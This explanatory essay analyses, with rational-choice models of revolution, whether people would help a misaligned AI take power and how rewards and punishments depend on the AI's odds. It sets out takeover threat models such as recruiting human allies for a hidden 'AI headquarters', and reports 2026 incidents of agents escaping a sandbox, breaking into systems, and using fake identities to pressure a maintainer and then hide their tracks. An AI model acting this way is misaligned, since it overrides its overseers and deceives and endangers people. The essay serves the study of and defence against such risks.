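# Why rewards for helping an AI take power, and punishments for it, depend on who wins

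## What a person gains or loses by helping an AI take power

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that a future AI system could try to take power from human governments and institutions. An AI that tried this would probably want human helpers. It could deliver most of what it promised them, such as wealth or safety under its rule, only after it had won. They would face prison or disgrace only if courts, police and public opinion survived the attempt intact. Someone deciding whether to help would therefore have to judge who is likely to win.

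### Misaligned AI and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers meant to give it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this problem to how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour they want, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they care about. Capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward, and some have knowingly broken rules to do so. The reward also depends only on what a system does, and why the system does it remains largely unknown, so a system that behaved well in training may behave very differently when people use it elsewhere. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

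Even an AI whose goal has nothing to do with harming humans could have a reason to escape their control, since they might otherwise switch it off or change its goal.

A takeover attempt is a deliberate effort by one or more AI systems to gain lasting power over humans against their will. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers a literal defeat, in which AIs become able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky supposes a system that can do whatever a human working remotely can do, and borrows rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that trained it could then run it for 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years,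 or some 300 million copies working for a year each. That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more machines. Karnofsky's point is that AIs no more able than humans could still rival them in numbers. The figures are guesses about a system that did not exist, but they could be wrong by a large factor without weakening that point much.

### Why an AI might still need people

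An AI workforce would run on servers that people can switch off, which Karnofsky treats as the AIs' main early weakness. If their intentions became obvious too soon, humans could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the machines. The AIs would need property beyond the reach of a shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters", and human allies could get it for them. The AIs would give the allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy premises in their own names. Because the headquarters would officially be human property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect. It might look like a group of people renting computers to run a trading strategy.

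A human can give an AI legal cover, and can give it physical access by plugging in a machine, opening a door or leaving a cable connected. An employee also knows things about a workplace that are hard to learn from outside, such as which alarms the night staff ignore. People with authority are even more useful, and Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs as targets for threats.

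An AI's need for human helpers is easy to overstate. Karnofsky acknowledges in his footnotes that an AI could rent server time by posing as an ordinary customer, or sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. If AIs already operated large numbers of robots and drones, they would also need less physical help from people. So human help probably becomes less valuable to an AI as the economy automates, and the people with the most to offer would be those approached early, when the AI's victory is still far from certain.

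But an AI may need very few helpers. Karnofsky also considers a cautious world in which humans have built few advanced AIs. There, a single system might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of allies and use the money they made together to grow. If a handful is enough, a punishment that deters nearly everyone may still leave the AI with the helpers it needs.

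### Opportunists, believers and people under pressure

Karnofsky writes that an AI could win allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once it is in charge. These methods produce quite different kinds of helper.

A penalty for aiding a rogue AI cannot deter a helper who has been deceived, because he does not think he is aiding one. He may think he is renting a warehouse for a trading firm, for example, though a penalty for carelessness might make him ask more questions. A coerced helper knows what she is doing but acts from fear. The threat of prison gives her something else to fear, but she may well think the AI's threat is more immediate.

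Believers help because they share the AI's aim or because they love the AI itself. The second motive is plausible, since some people are already very fond of chatbot companions. Believers don't need a reward and may accept punishment out of loyalty.

The opportunist, who has no such attachment, understands what the AI is trying to do and helps only because he expects to come out ahead. If the reward looks doubtful or the risk too great, he stays out.

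A collaborator is anyone who knowingly helps a misaligned AI gain or keep power over humans, whether out of belief or for gain. A holdout is someone who gets the offer and refuses. Opportunists are the collaborators whom a reward can win over and a punishment can deter, so a study of incentives is mostly about them. A person's category can change. A landlord who unknowingly rents a warehouse to such an AI may find out partway through and carry on because the money is good, which makes him an opportunist. He may also carry on because the AI can now expose what he has already done.

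*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses the word more loosely, applying the label "AI collaborationists" to people who side with AI in a broad sense. It predicts that they will face growing moral criticism as the threat of disempowerment becomes clearer. Its example is the computer scientist Sutton, who became a partner in Keen Technologies, a company that wants to build autonomous systems able to outperform humans at most economically useful work. That work is lawful and done openly, which makes it very different from secretly renting servers for a system that means to seize power.

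### The four outcomes

Suppose an AI has escaped its developer's control and asks a technician at a data centre to keep one row of machines running and leave them off the inventory. It tells her truthfully what the machines are for, and promises her wealth and protection once it is in power. She can help or refuse, and in either case the AI may succeed or fail.

| | The AI wins | Humans win |
|---|---|---|
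| **She helps** | She is due the promised reward | She faces the threatened punishment |
| **She refuses** | She gets no reward, and lives with whatever the AI does to holdouts | Her life goes on as before |

The reward and the punishment are both outcome-dependent, meaning that the technician receives the reward only if the AI wins and the punishment only if humans win. A fifty-year sentence is no threat if no human court can impose it, and an estate promised by an AI is worth nothing once engineers have wiped the AI's servers. To weigh the reward against the punishment, she needs some sense of how likely each side is to win. As the AI's victory looks more likely, the reward counts for more and the punishment for less, until at some point she expects to gain more by helping than by refusing.

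A person's decision to help depends on her own estimate of the AI's chances. If she wrongly believes that the AI is bound to win, she will discount the prison sentence as heavily as if she were right. This gives the AI a motive to exaggerate its chances and human governments a motive to play them down.

The bottom row also matters, because an AI can threaten people who refuse as well as reward those who help. The threat, like the reward, takes effect only if the AI wins, so it makes refusing look worse in the cases where helping already looks good. Humans could improve the bottom right-hand cell by rewarding people who refuse and report the AI's approach.

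The table leaves out gains and losses that come before the contest is over. The AI might send the technician cryptocurrency in advance, an upfront payment that she keeps whoever wins, unless someone confiscates it. While human institutions are still working, her employer might catch and dismiss her, or the police might arrest her. She would suffer these immediate losses whoever wins. Gains and losses of this kind belong in both cells of the top row, so their weight doesn't depend on the AI's chances of winning in the way that the others' does.

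The table's two columns also simplify how such a contest might end. Karnofsky describes an AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. Humans would still govern most of the world. A collaborator living at the headquarters might collect her reward beyond the reach of police, while one who stayed home might go to prison for the same act. The reward in the top left cell is uncertain too, since a victorious AI might not pay.

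### How real the question is in late 2026

There is no known case of an AI attempting a takeover, but in a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes an agent as a language model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or login credentials, and decides its own steps. On 18 June, an agent belonging to the AI company OpenAI was researching a question about public healthcare spending. When its search was blocked, it broke into an Australian government site that holds aggregate Medicare statistics and no individual claims. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government.

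The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, a closed environment with one supervised link to the outside. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), the models found a flaw in that link on 9 July, reached the open internet, and two days later broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days with no direct human instruction. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) adds that the models used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for their task. Anthropic, another developer, then found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

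An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closest to the technician's situation because the agent needed a particular person's approval. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff gave seven models a hacking challenge, with 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

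AISI notes that its staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent thought the scenario was fictional, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

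Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) records three further incidents in October, in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an outside firm's evaluation, without reaching private data. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

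A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Some of these episodes came near that for a few days, but that is different from a bid for power over people. In the June and July cases, the agents seem to have been pursuing their tasks by means nobody had approved. OpenAI described the behaviour in its July tests as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

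There appear to be no news reports of anyone knowingly helping such a system. People did contribute to the incidents by disabling safeguards and misconfiguring tests, but out of poor judgment, not because they wanted an agent to gain power. The legal argument has therefore been about the companies. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models with criminal intent.

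We can't conclude much from the lack of known cases, because a collaborator would have every reason to hide and investigators have been slow to notice even the agents. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not detected them. A more likely explanation is that no agent has yet had much to offer. AISI describes deceit and pressure on the maintainer but doesn't mention a bribe, and nobody in 2026 had good reason to think that the agent behind those fake accounts would soon take power. The maintainer did have something the agent was trying to get, though, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent, and only narrowly.

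## Why threats weaken as the AI's odds rise

The technician's choice resembles one that economists have studied for half a century: whether to join a revolution. A rebel may get money or a post in the new government if the revolution succeeds, and risks prison only if the old government survives. The classic treatment is Gordon Tullock's *The paradox of revolution* (1971).

### Joining a revolution

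Tullock's potential rebel lives under a government that he and his neighbours would like to see fall. If it falls, they all benefit, including those who stayed at home, so the general benefit gives him a reason to join only if his joining makes the rebels more likely to win. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, distinguish three cases: the rebels win without him, they lose even with him, or the two sides are so evenly matched that he tips the balance. His joining brings about the benefit only in the third case, and in a large country he will think it very unlikely that one more person could decide the outcome.

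That leaves his private gains and losses. Tullock counted a reward if the revolution succeeds, a penalty if it fails, the risk of injury in the fighting, and an "entertainment value", since people will take small risks for fun. He concluded, "The discounted value of the rewards and punishment is the crucial factor" (quoted in Tännsjö 2007, *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*). Discounting a reward here means multiplying it by the chance of getting it.

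Each of these items has a counterpart in the technician's case.

| Joining a revolution | Helping an AI take power | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the revolution succeeds | Perceived odds of an AI victory | q |
| Private reward if it succeeds | Promised reward R, times her trust k that the AI would pay | kR |
| Private penalty if it fails | Threatened punishment S, times the conviction chance d | dS |
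| Expected injury in the fighting | Immediate cost | C |
| Entertainment value | Upfront payment | A |
| Reprisals against the old government's defenders | Harm to holdouts | T |

The last row fits least well. Someone who sits out a revolution can often stay neutral, but the technician has refused the AI directly and could be punished for that alone.

Tullock argues that too few people rebel against a bad government because each of them expects to make no difference. Similarly, an AI takeover would harm nearly everybody, but if the technician thinks her choice won't affect whether the AI wins, her own share of that harm gives her no selfish reason to refuse to help it.

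### The switching threshold

If the technician helps, she gets A and loses C, whoever wins. If the AI wins, which she thinks has probability q, she also collects R, provided that it keeps its word. If humans win, with probability 1 − q, she suffers S if they catch and convict her. Refusing costs her T if the AI wins and nothing otherwise. On average, then, she does better by helping when

A + q(kR + T) > C + (1 − q)dS

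T is on the left because escaping that harm is one of the things she gains by helping. Setting the two sides equal and solving for q gives her switching threshold:

q* = (dS + C − A) / (kR + T + dS)

She expects to do better by helping than by refusing only if the AI's chance of winning is above q*. If q* is greater than 1, she expects to do better by refusing, whatever the AI's chance.

*Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) describes a rebel's calculation in nearly the same form. The rebel faces a penalty if the government survives and gets a material reward if it falls. The technician's rule is the same as Apolte's when A, C and T are zero. Apolte also multiplies the penalty by a factor that varies from person to person and may reflect how much each dislikes risk, so the same threat gives different people different thresholds.

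As a made-up example, suppose the worst sentence the technician's country's courts can impose is life in prison, and set its badness for her at S = 200. If humans win, she has an even chance of conviction, so d = 0.5 and dS = 100. After allowing for the chance that the AI breaks its word, she values the promised reward at 20, a tenth as much as avoiding life in prison. All the other terms are zero. Then q* = 100/120, or 0.83.

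A modest reward outweighs an even chance of life in prison once she thinks the AI has about an 83% chance of winning. A colleague who dreads prison twice as much would switch at 91%, and one who dreads it half as much would switch at 71%.

If the AI's chance of winning is q, the punishment's severity S must reach 40q/(1 − q) to deter her. At that severity, the expected punishment, (1 − q) × 0.5 × S, equals the expected reward, 20q.

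| Perceived odds q | Expected reward | Expected punishment if S = 200 | Punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 90 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.83 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 10 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 1 | 3,960 |

When the AI's odds of winning rise from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected reward for helping it barely changes, but the expected punishment falls to a tenth of what it was, because the chance of a human victory falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. To deter her as well as before, the sentence would have to be eleven times as bad. While she still thinks the AI is unlikely to win, a minor penalty is enough, so ordinary criminal law may work quite well against people approached early.

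Punishment can only be so severe. In the example the maximum is 200, and even that cannot deter her once q is above 0.83. Even if humans were certain to convict her after winning, that threshold would rise only to 0.91. Punishment may also be limited by what a government can or will do. Apolte notes that when people abandon a regime quickly, stopping them may take a bigger increase in penalties than the government can enforce, or one that it shies away from on ethical grounds.

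Some accounts of real revolutions fit this pattern. Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023), in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, point out that Russia's economy and public finances were improving before 1914, so growing misery can't explain why the tsar fell when he did. They put more weight on the First World War, which killed many loyal officers and used up money that could have bought off opponents. A defeated government looks weak, so its threats frighten fewer people. Their account is a narrative because the data for a statistical test do not exist. Wintrobe (2003), in *Rational Revolutions*, similarly thinks repression may provoke people to mobilise if they see the state as weak but is unlikely to do so if they see it as strong.

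### Costs that come before the outcome

Now suppose that helping also brings an immediate loss of 10. The threshold becomes 110/120, or 0.92. Doubling the punishment from 200 to 400 instead would raise it only to 0.91, so a loss of 10 that she takes whoever wins raises the threshold slightly more than an extra 200 of punishment that depends on a human victory.

The gap grows as the odds rise. At q = 0.99 a punishment of 200 weighs only 1 in her calculation, whereas the immediate cost still weighs 10. As q approaches 1, the punishment drops out altogether and the rule shrinks to

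A + kR + T > C

If A and T are zero and kR is 20, any C above 20 deters the technician at every value of q. Even if she were certain the AI would win, she would lose more by helping than the reward was worth to her. Employers and governments could raise C through blacklists, public shaming or deposits that helpers forfeit if they are discovered.

C is an expected loss, so it depends on her chance of being found out before the contest ends. Suppose she would lose a career and reputation worth 100 to her if she were discovered. If the chance of discovery is one in four, C is 25 and she refuses at any odds. If it is one in ten, C is 10 and she helps once q is above 0.92.

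Part of a prison sentence can come before the outcome and part after it. If a court gives her twenty years and the AI wins two years into the sentence, the AI may well release her from the other eighteen. Only the time served before the outcome counts toward C. So a takeover lasting a few weeks would leave very little time to punish her before it ended, however quickly the courts moved, while one lasting years would leave a lot.

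Upfront payments likewise keep their value when the AI's odds are low. When the AI has almost no chance of winning, its promises are worth almost nothing, and only what it pays in advance can attract an opportunist. Revolutionary movements have recruited this way. Courtois and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Popkin of how Vietnamese peasants came to join the fight against French rule. The Viet Minh and several religious movements won them over by representing them in court against landlords and getting their rents reduced. Peasants who joined got these benefits without having to wait for victory.

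### Losses that an AI victory would cancel

An immediate loss still deters the technician as q approaches 1 only if she would value what she lost even after an AI victory. Suppose the police can seize savings worth 25 to her as soon as they discover what she has done, and she thinks discovery certain. If she would miss the savings whoever won, the seizure would deter her at any odds, since 25 is more than 20. But she may expect an AI victory to make money useless, either because the AI would provide for its helpers or because it would replace the economy in which money buys things. She would then miss the savings only if humans won, so the loss has the same effect as a punishment, and her threshold is 125/145, or 0.86.

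A bigger fine doesn't solve the problem. Even if it took savings worth 1,000 to her, a loss five times as bad as a life sentence, she would still help the AI if she thought its chance of winning was above about 0.98.

Hardly any loss is purely financial, though. She would have to live without her savings until the contest was over, and several years of poverty would hurt her even if she became rich afterward. She would also want back the years she spent in a cell, and perhaps her family's respect. A threat deters her at every q only if the part of the loss that would still matter to her after an AI victory exceeds 20.

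She may discount an upfront payment in the same way. If the AI sends her cryptocurrency and she expects its victory to make cryptocurrency worthless, she will value the payment mainly for the cases where the AI loses.

The AI could promise that, if it won, it would restore what a helper had lost as punishment, such as her job or house, though it could not give back two years spent in prison. The more she trusted the promise, the more an immediate loss would again depend on who won.

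### Certainty and severity of punishment

The rule depends on d and S only through their product, so doubling either the chance of conviction or the sentence raises the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91. People do not seem to treat the two as interchangeable. Dempster and colleagues cite Silver (1974), who compared choosing to become a revolutionary with choosing to become a criminal, and there is far more evidence about criminals.

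In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews that evidence and singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Three found no effect. Federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, took over gun cases and obtained much longer sentences, but gun killings did not appear to fall. In Florida, young people did not commit noticeably fewer crimes after turning 18, when they face adult courts and much harsher penalties. In a national survey, young men reaching adulthood raised their estimate of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour.

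The remaining two did find that the threat of prison had an effect. California threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, though the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial, the threat of a short jail term, almost certain if they still did not pay, led many people to pay overdue court-ordered fines.

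Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people or none, so the ceiling on S limits deterrence more than it first appears to. If the technician sees little difference between twenty years and life, the worst punishment a court can threaten may feel to her more like 120 than 200, which would lower her threshold to 0.75.

The evidence on policing is stronger. In September 1944 German forces occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crime immediately rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to deter, was less affected. In Washington, DC, crime around the Mall fell on days when terrorism alerts brought out more officers.

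According to Nagin, the main deterrent is the certainty of getting caught. A punishment follows a crime only if the police find the offender, prosecutors bring charges and a court convicts, so the chance of punishment is the product of three probabilities. The technician's d of 0.5 might be an 80 percent chance of discovery, times a 90 percent chance of charges, times a 70 percent chance of conviction. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters people concerns the chance of discovery.

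One explanation Nagin offers is that arrest leads to informal penalties, such as disapproval from friends and family and the loss of a job, which may hurt a person more than the sentence does. If so, the most effective part of ordinary punishment is also the part most likely to reach a collaborator before the contest ends. In the rule, these informal penalties belong to C rather than S. The technician has a career and a professional reputation to lose, so they might matter more to her than to many of the young offenders in these studies.

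Criminologists have paid much less attention to the speed of punishment. Nagin notes that even in theory its effect is unclear, since people prefer to pay a fine later but may want to get a prison term over with. A collaborator has a particular reason to care about timing, because she may escape whatever part of the penalty remains when the AI wins.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is known. Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, argue that we still know little about when legal penalties deter crime at all. Every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed, and a study of one of these measures its effect only at the levels of the other two present in that study. For example, longer sentences might begin to matter only once the chance of punishment passes some level.

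The technician's chance of punishment is (1 − q)d. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, that comes to 5 percent. Even if humans were certain to convict her after winning, it would be only 10 percent, because nobody can punish her if the AI wins. If severity deters only when punishment is likely, harsher treason-style sentences for helping an AI will do least to deter the people who most expect it to win.

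Mears and Stafford also revive a suggestion by Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century founder of deterrence theory, that governments should reward lawful behaviour as well as punish crime. For the technician, a bounty paid at once for reporting the AI's approach would work like an immediate cost of helping, since she gives it up by saying yes. A bounty above 20 would be enough to deter her at every q, if she would still value it after an AI victory.

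### When nobody knows the odds

The rule assumes the technician has a single value for q, but nobody has observed an AI takeover from which to estimate one. She may think only that the AI's chances are between 0.6 and 0.95, with her threshold in the middle of that range. She might then delay her decision, which helps humans if the AI needs her now but helps the AI if it can wait until she is surer.

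The estimates of d and S would also be rough. Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* reports that people have a generally correct but imperfect idea of the punishments the law allows, and that they respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally. Offenders who get away with a crime tend to lower their estimate of the risk, so a technician who hides one machine and hears nothing about it may be readier to hide a whole row.

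Mistakes about q matter most when q is close to 1. If someone's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the punishment needed to deter them rises from 40 to 60, but if it rises from 0.89 to 0.99, the punishment needed rises from about 320 to 3,960.

### Loyalty and conscience

The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that people act out of self-interest. Courtois and colleagues report that the economist James Buchanan, Tullock's co-author, thought revolutionaries were among the hardest cases for a theory of rational self-interest. They give the example of Lenin, who told young workers in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. Only days before the Sandinistas won in Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega doubted that he would live to see their victory. Neither man can have been counting much on a reward, and an AI's believers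 might not be either.

Concern for other people can also keep someone from helping. Tännsjö argues that Tullock was wrong to drop the common good from the calculation. One person's chance of deciding the outcome may be tiny, but if she cares about others she must multiply it by the number of people affected. Suppose an AI takeover would be as bad for each of 8 billion people as life in prison, which is 200 on the technician's scale, and her help has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. The expected harm to herself is 0.0002, which she can ignore, but the expected harm to everyone together is 1.6 million. She would take a reward worth 20 only if she cared about a stranger less than one eighty-thousandth as much as about herself.

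Few people are that selfish, and few reason this way. But the argument doesn't require great altruism, and it is stronger when an AI has few helpers and depends on each of them. However, it too weakens as the AI's odds rise. If the technician is convinced that the AI will win whatever she does, her chance of making a difference falls towards zero, and so does the expected harm.

People may also overestimate how much their own actions matter. Wintrobe describes interviews by Opp and Ruehl with East Germans who had demonstrated in Leipzig in 1989, most of whom believed their individual actions were important. In a crowd that size the belief was probably false, but it brought them onto the streets. A technician who feels personally responsible for what happens might refuse to help an AI for a similar reason.

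Someone may refuse out of conscience, because she thinks betraying other people is wrong, whether or not her refusal changes anything. Courtois and colleagues explain that Silver added a "psychic income" to Tullock's scheme to cover a sense of duty to one's class, country, God or humanity, as well as a taste for adventure. In the technician's rule, guilt over betraying her species would count as an immediate loss. She would feel it whoever won, and if it exceeded 20, she would refuse at every value of q.

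Adding terms such as guilt or devotion makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because a large enough value for one of them can explain any choice after the fact. Wintrobe quotes a critic, Thompson, who says of the East German case that without such terms the rational-choice theory of revolution "has been falsified".

According to a former colleague who writes the blog Bet On It, Tullock thought that most people are self-interested most of the time and pretend to be less selfish than they are. The model doesn't require even that much selfishness, because an AI may need only a handful of helpers. Decent technicians help mainly if one of them notices what an unscrupulous colleague is doing.

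Loyalty may also weaken as the AI's odds rise. Drawing on research in social psychology, Tännsjö argues that members of an oppressed group act together only if they believe they can change their situation and think it unlikely that they could individually join the group that oppresses them. When joining looks possible, most people seem to prefer it to collective action, even if they think the arrangement unjust. An AI that looks sure to win and offers the technician a place on its side would undermine both conditions.

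## Whether a victorious AI would pay its helpers

The technician values the AI's promise at 20, perhaps because it offers an estate worth 40 to her and she thinks she has an even chance of getting it if the AI wins. If she thought the chance was only one in four, the promise would be worth 10 and her threshold would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. If she were certain the AI would cheat her, her threshold would be 1, and no promise would persuade her to help, however sure she was that the AI would win.

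Someone promised a reward for helping an AI take power has reason to doubt she would receive it, because the AI will already have what it wanted from her by the time the reward is due. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone gains by making a promise now and gains again by breaking it later. The person who was promised something can usually retaliate by suing, complaining publicly or refusing to deal again. Nobody could do any of these things to an AI that had won completely.

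### A ruler and his captains

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies the same difficulty in human politics. The ruler of an imaginary island collects a steady income from it. Challengers arrive at random, and each side fights with the help of captains, who risk a battle only if they expect enough income afterwards. Between battles the ruler can govern without the captains, so he is tempted not to pay them.

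The promises a ruler can credibly make to his captains depend on how they could respond if he cheated. An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, that man stops fighting for him but the others never hear of it. If a ruler gathers his captains in a court, they would all learn of any cheating. In a weak court they would desert him when the next challenger came, and in a strong court they could bring him down at once.

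In Myerson's numerical example, an absolute ruler can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains each, and a ruler with a weak court can't if they have more than about 16. A ruler with a strong court can compete against rivals with as many as 38. When every leader has a strong court, each ends up with 30 captains and pays them 83 percent of the island's revenue. Against rivals with 30 captains, a ruler who paid nobody after winning could expect income worth 360 before the next challenger removed him, while one who kept paying could expect at most about 109. He would therefore stop paying, even though he would lose the next battle, unless his court could remove him immediately.

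The threat of desertion also weakens as challenges become rarer. Myerson proves that a ruler with a weak court pays out less than pλ/(r + λ) of his revenue, where p is his chance of winning a battle, λ is how often challengers arrive and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. With evenly matched armies and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the limit is 40 percent if a challenger comes every five years on average, about 8 percent if one comes every hundred years, and zero if none will ever come.

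An AI that won a lasting and complete victory would have no challengers, so only a strong court could hold it to its promises. The technician and the AI's other helpers would have to be able to overthrow it themselves, which they could do only while it still ran on machines they controlled. They might not even know of one another, because a hidden AI has good reason to keep its recruits apart so that one arrest doesn't expose the rest. But recruits who have never met can't act together if the AI cheats one of them. Myerson similarly suggests that a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a safe base because its activists have to meet to trust their leaders' promises.

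A seat on a council of human allies would not reassure a helper much. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other elites enough access to the state to become possible challengers.

If the AI won only a partial victory, holding a fortified headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes and surrounded by hostile governments, it would still need human allies and would have to worry about its reputation with them. The technician should therefore trust its promise more if she expects a long stand-off than if she expects total conquest. This complicates the idea that rewards gain value as the AI's odds improve, because her trust, k, may fall as q rises. Suppose q reaches 0.95, but the AI has become so dominant that she now gives it only a one-in-ten chance of paying. The promise is then worth 4 to her and her threshold is 0.96, so she refuses.

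A potential helper might not reason carefully about whether the AI would pay her. Myerson admits that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their courtiers, and he treats such tyrannies as exceptions that depended on early supporters misjudging what their leader would do. An AI would need only a few supporters to make the same mistake.

### Helping uses up the helper's leverage

The technician has the most bargaining power before she does what the AI asks. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines a similar problem between whole populations. War destroys resources that both sides want, so there should usually be some division of them that both prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, its promise to respect today's division isn't believable, because it will soon be able to demand more.

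Some bargains shift power themselves. Goldstein's example is an AI agreeing to have an off-switch, which would weaken it and so makes a compromise hard to reach. The technician's bargain strengthens the AI instead. Each month that she keeps the row of machines running gives the AI more time to copy itself elsewhere, and it needs her less.

People also keep bargains because each side can retaliate if the other treats it badly. Goldstein doubts this would work well between humans and AIs, since AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to threaten. A single employee who had helped an AI would be even less able to retaliate.

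Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of bargaining don't apply when the gap in power is very large, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. So his account fits the months in which an AI is recruiting. If the AI then won completely, the technician would be in a weaker position than any party Goldstein describes.

### Reasons an AI might keep its word

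If several AIs took power together, they would form something like Myerson's court. Each would need the others' trust, and might lose some of it by breaking a promise to a human. But Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people whom his courtiers regard as aliens without losing standing at court, and AIs might well see human helpers that way. Courtiers can also come to treat other obligations as binding on their ruler. A group of AIs could therefore adopt a rule of paying humans who had helped them, but the technician has no way of finding out whether they have.

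Continued need for human labour looks like a firmer reason to pay helpers. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), models an AI far more capable than any person that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. In one version, no government can punish the AI and nobody can flee. If it seizes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year, so it may do better by taxing part of their output each year. Suppose seizure yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while the tax yields 30 every year. By Thompson's condition, the AI taxes if it values next year's gains at 78 percent or more of this year's. He expects it to be that patient, because a digital system has no natural lifespan.

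But the AI spares people for what they will produce, whatever they did during the takeover, so the technician would have no better claim than a neighbour who refused to help. In this version the AI never buys anything, because it always gains more by taxing. If the technician believed Thompson, she would expect neither a reward for helping nor any special harm for refusing, and her threshold would be 1. His argument is good news for humanity, and it would also discourage collaborators if people accepted it.

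Trade gives a victorious AI a reason to pay its helpers only while it needs people. Thompson expects it to need them because even an AI better than humans at everything might have more valuable uses for its computing time than mining zinc. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, is much less hopeful. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people shares resources with them only to keep them working. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need a tenth of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI could keep 95 percent of its output without them, it would lose by giving up a tenth of the resources to save the other 5 percent. In this example, trade alone can leave people as well off as before only if the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If robots could build and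 run the AI's machines, it might lose nothing. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, and suggests that people might bribe it to limit the incidental damage it did to them.

Rewarding its helpers may also cost the AI so little that it needs hardly any reason to do it. If it had a thousand helpers and gave each a ten-millionth of the world's output, which today would be roughly 10 million dollars a year, the total would be 0.01 percent of output. An AI that cared even slightly about keeping its word would pay that. But the low cost wouldn't make an AI care about keeping its word, and one that wants as many paperclips as possible would count 0.01 percent as a loss.

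The best reason to trust the AI's promise might be that developers try to train their systems to be honest, and some of that honesty could survive in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong. The technician would have to believe that the training had made the AI honest with her but not loyal to people, even though it was asking her to deceive her employer. AIs might be able to give each other better evidence. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal for rewarding AIs that side with humans, suggests that advanced AIs could change their own source code to make commitments that others can check. A technician probably couldn't check such a change, or know that the AI wouldn't reverse it later.

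Someone might side with an AI because humans seem even less reliable. Governments change and often forget what earlier governments promised, whereas a single AI could remember its debts and pay them all. But an AI that could bind itself to reward a technician once it held all the power could presumably also bind itself to a peaceful agreement with governments, and get rich by working for them. An AI that tries to seize power anyway may be unable or unwilling to make binding promises. Alternatively, it may have been willing to accept a peaceful deal but not trusted humans to honour it. Even then, keeping small promises while courts and police could still punish it would be weak evidence of what it would do once they couldn't.

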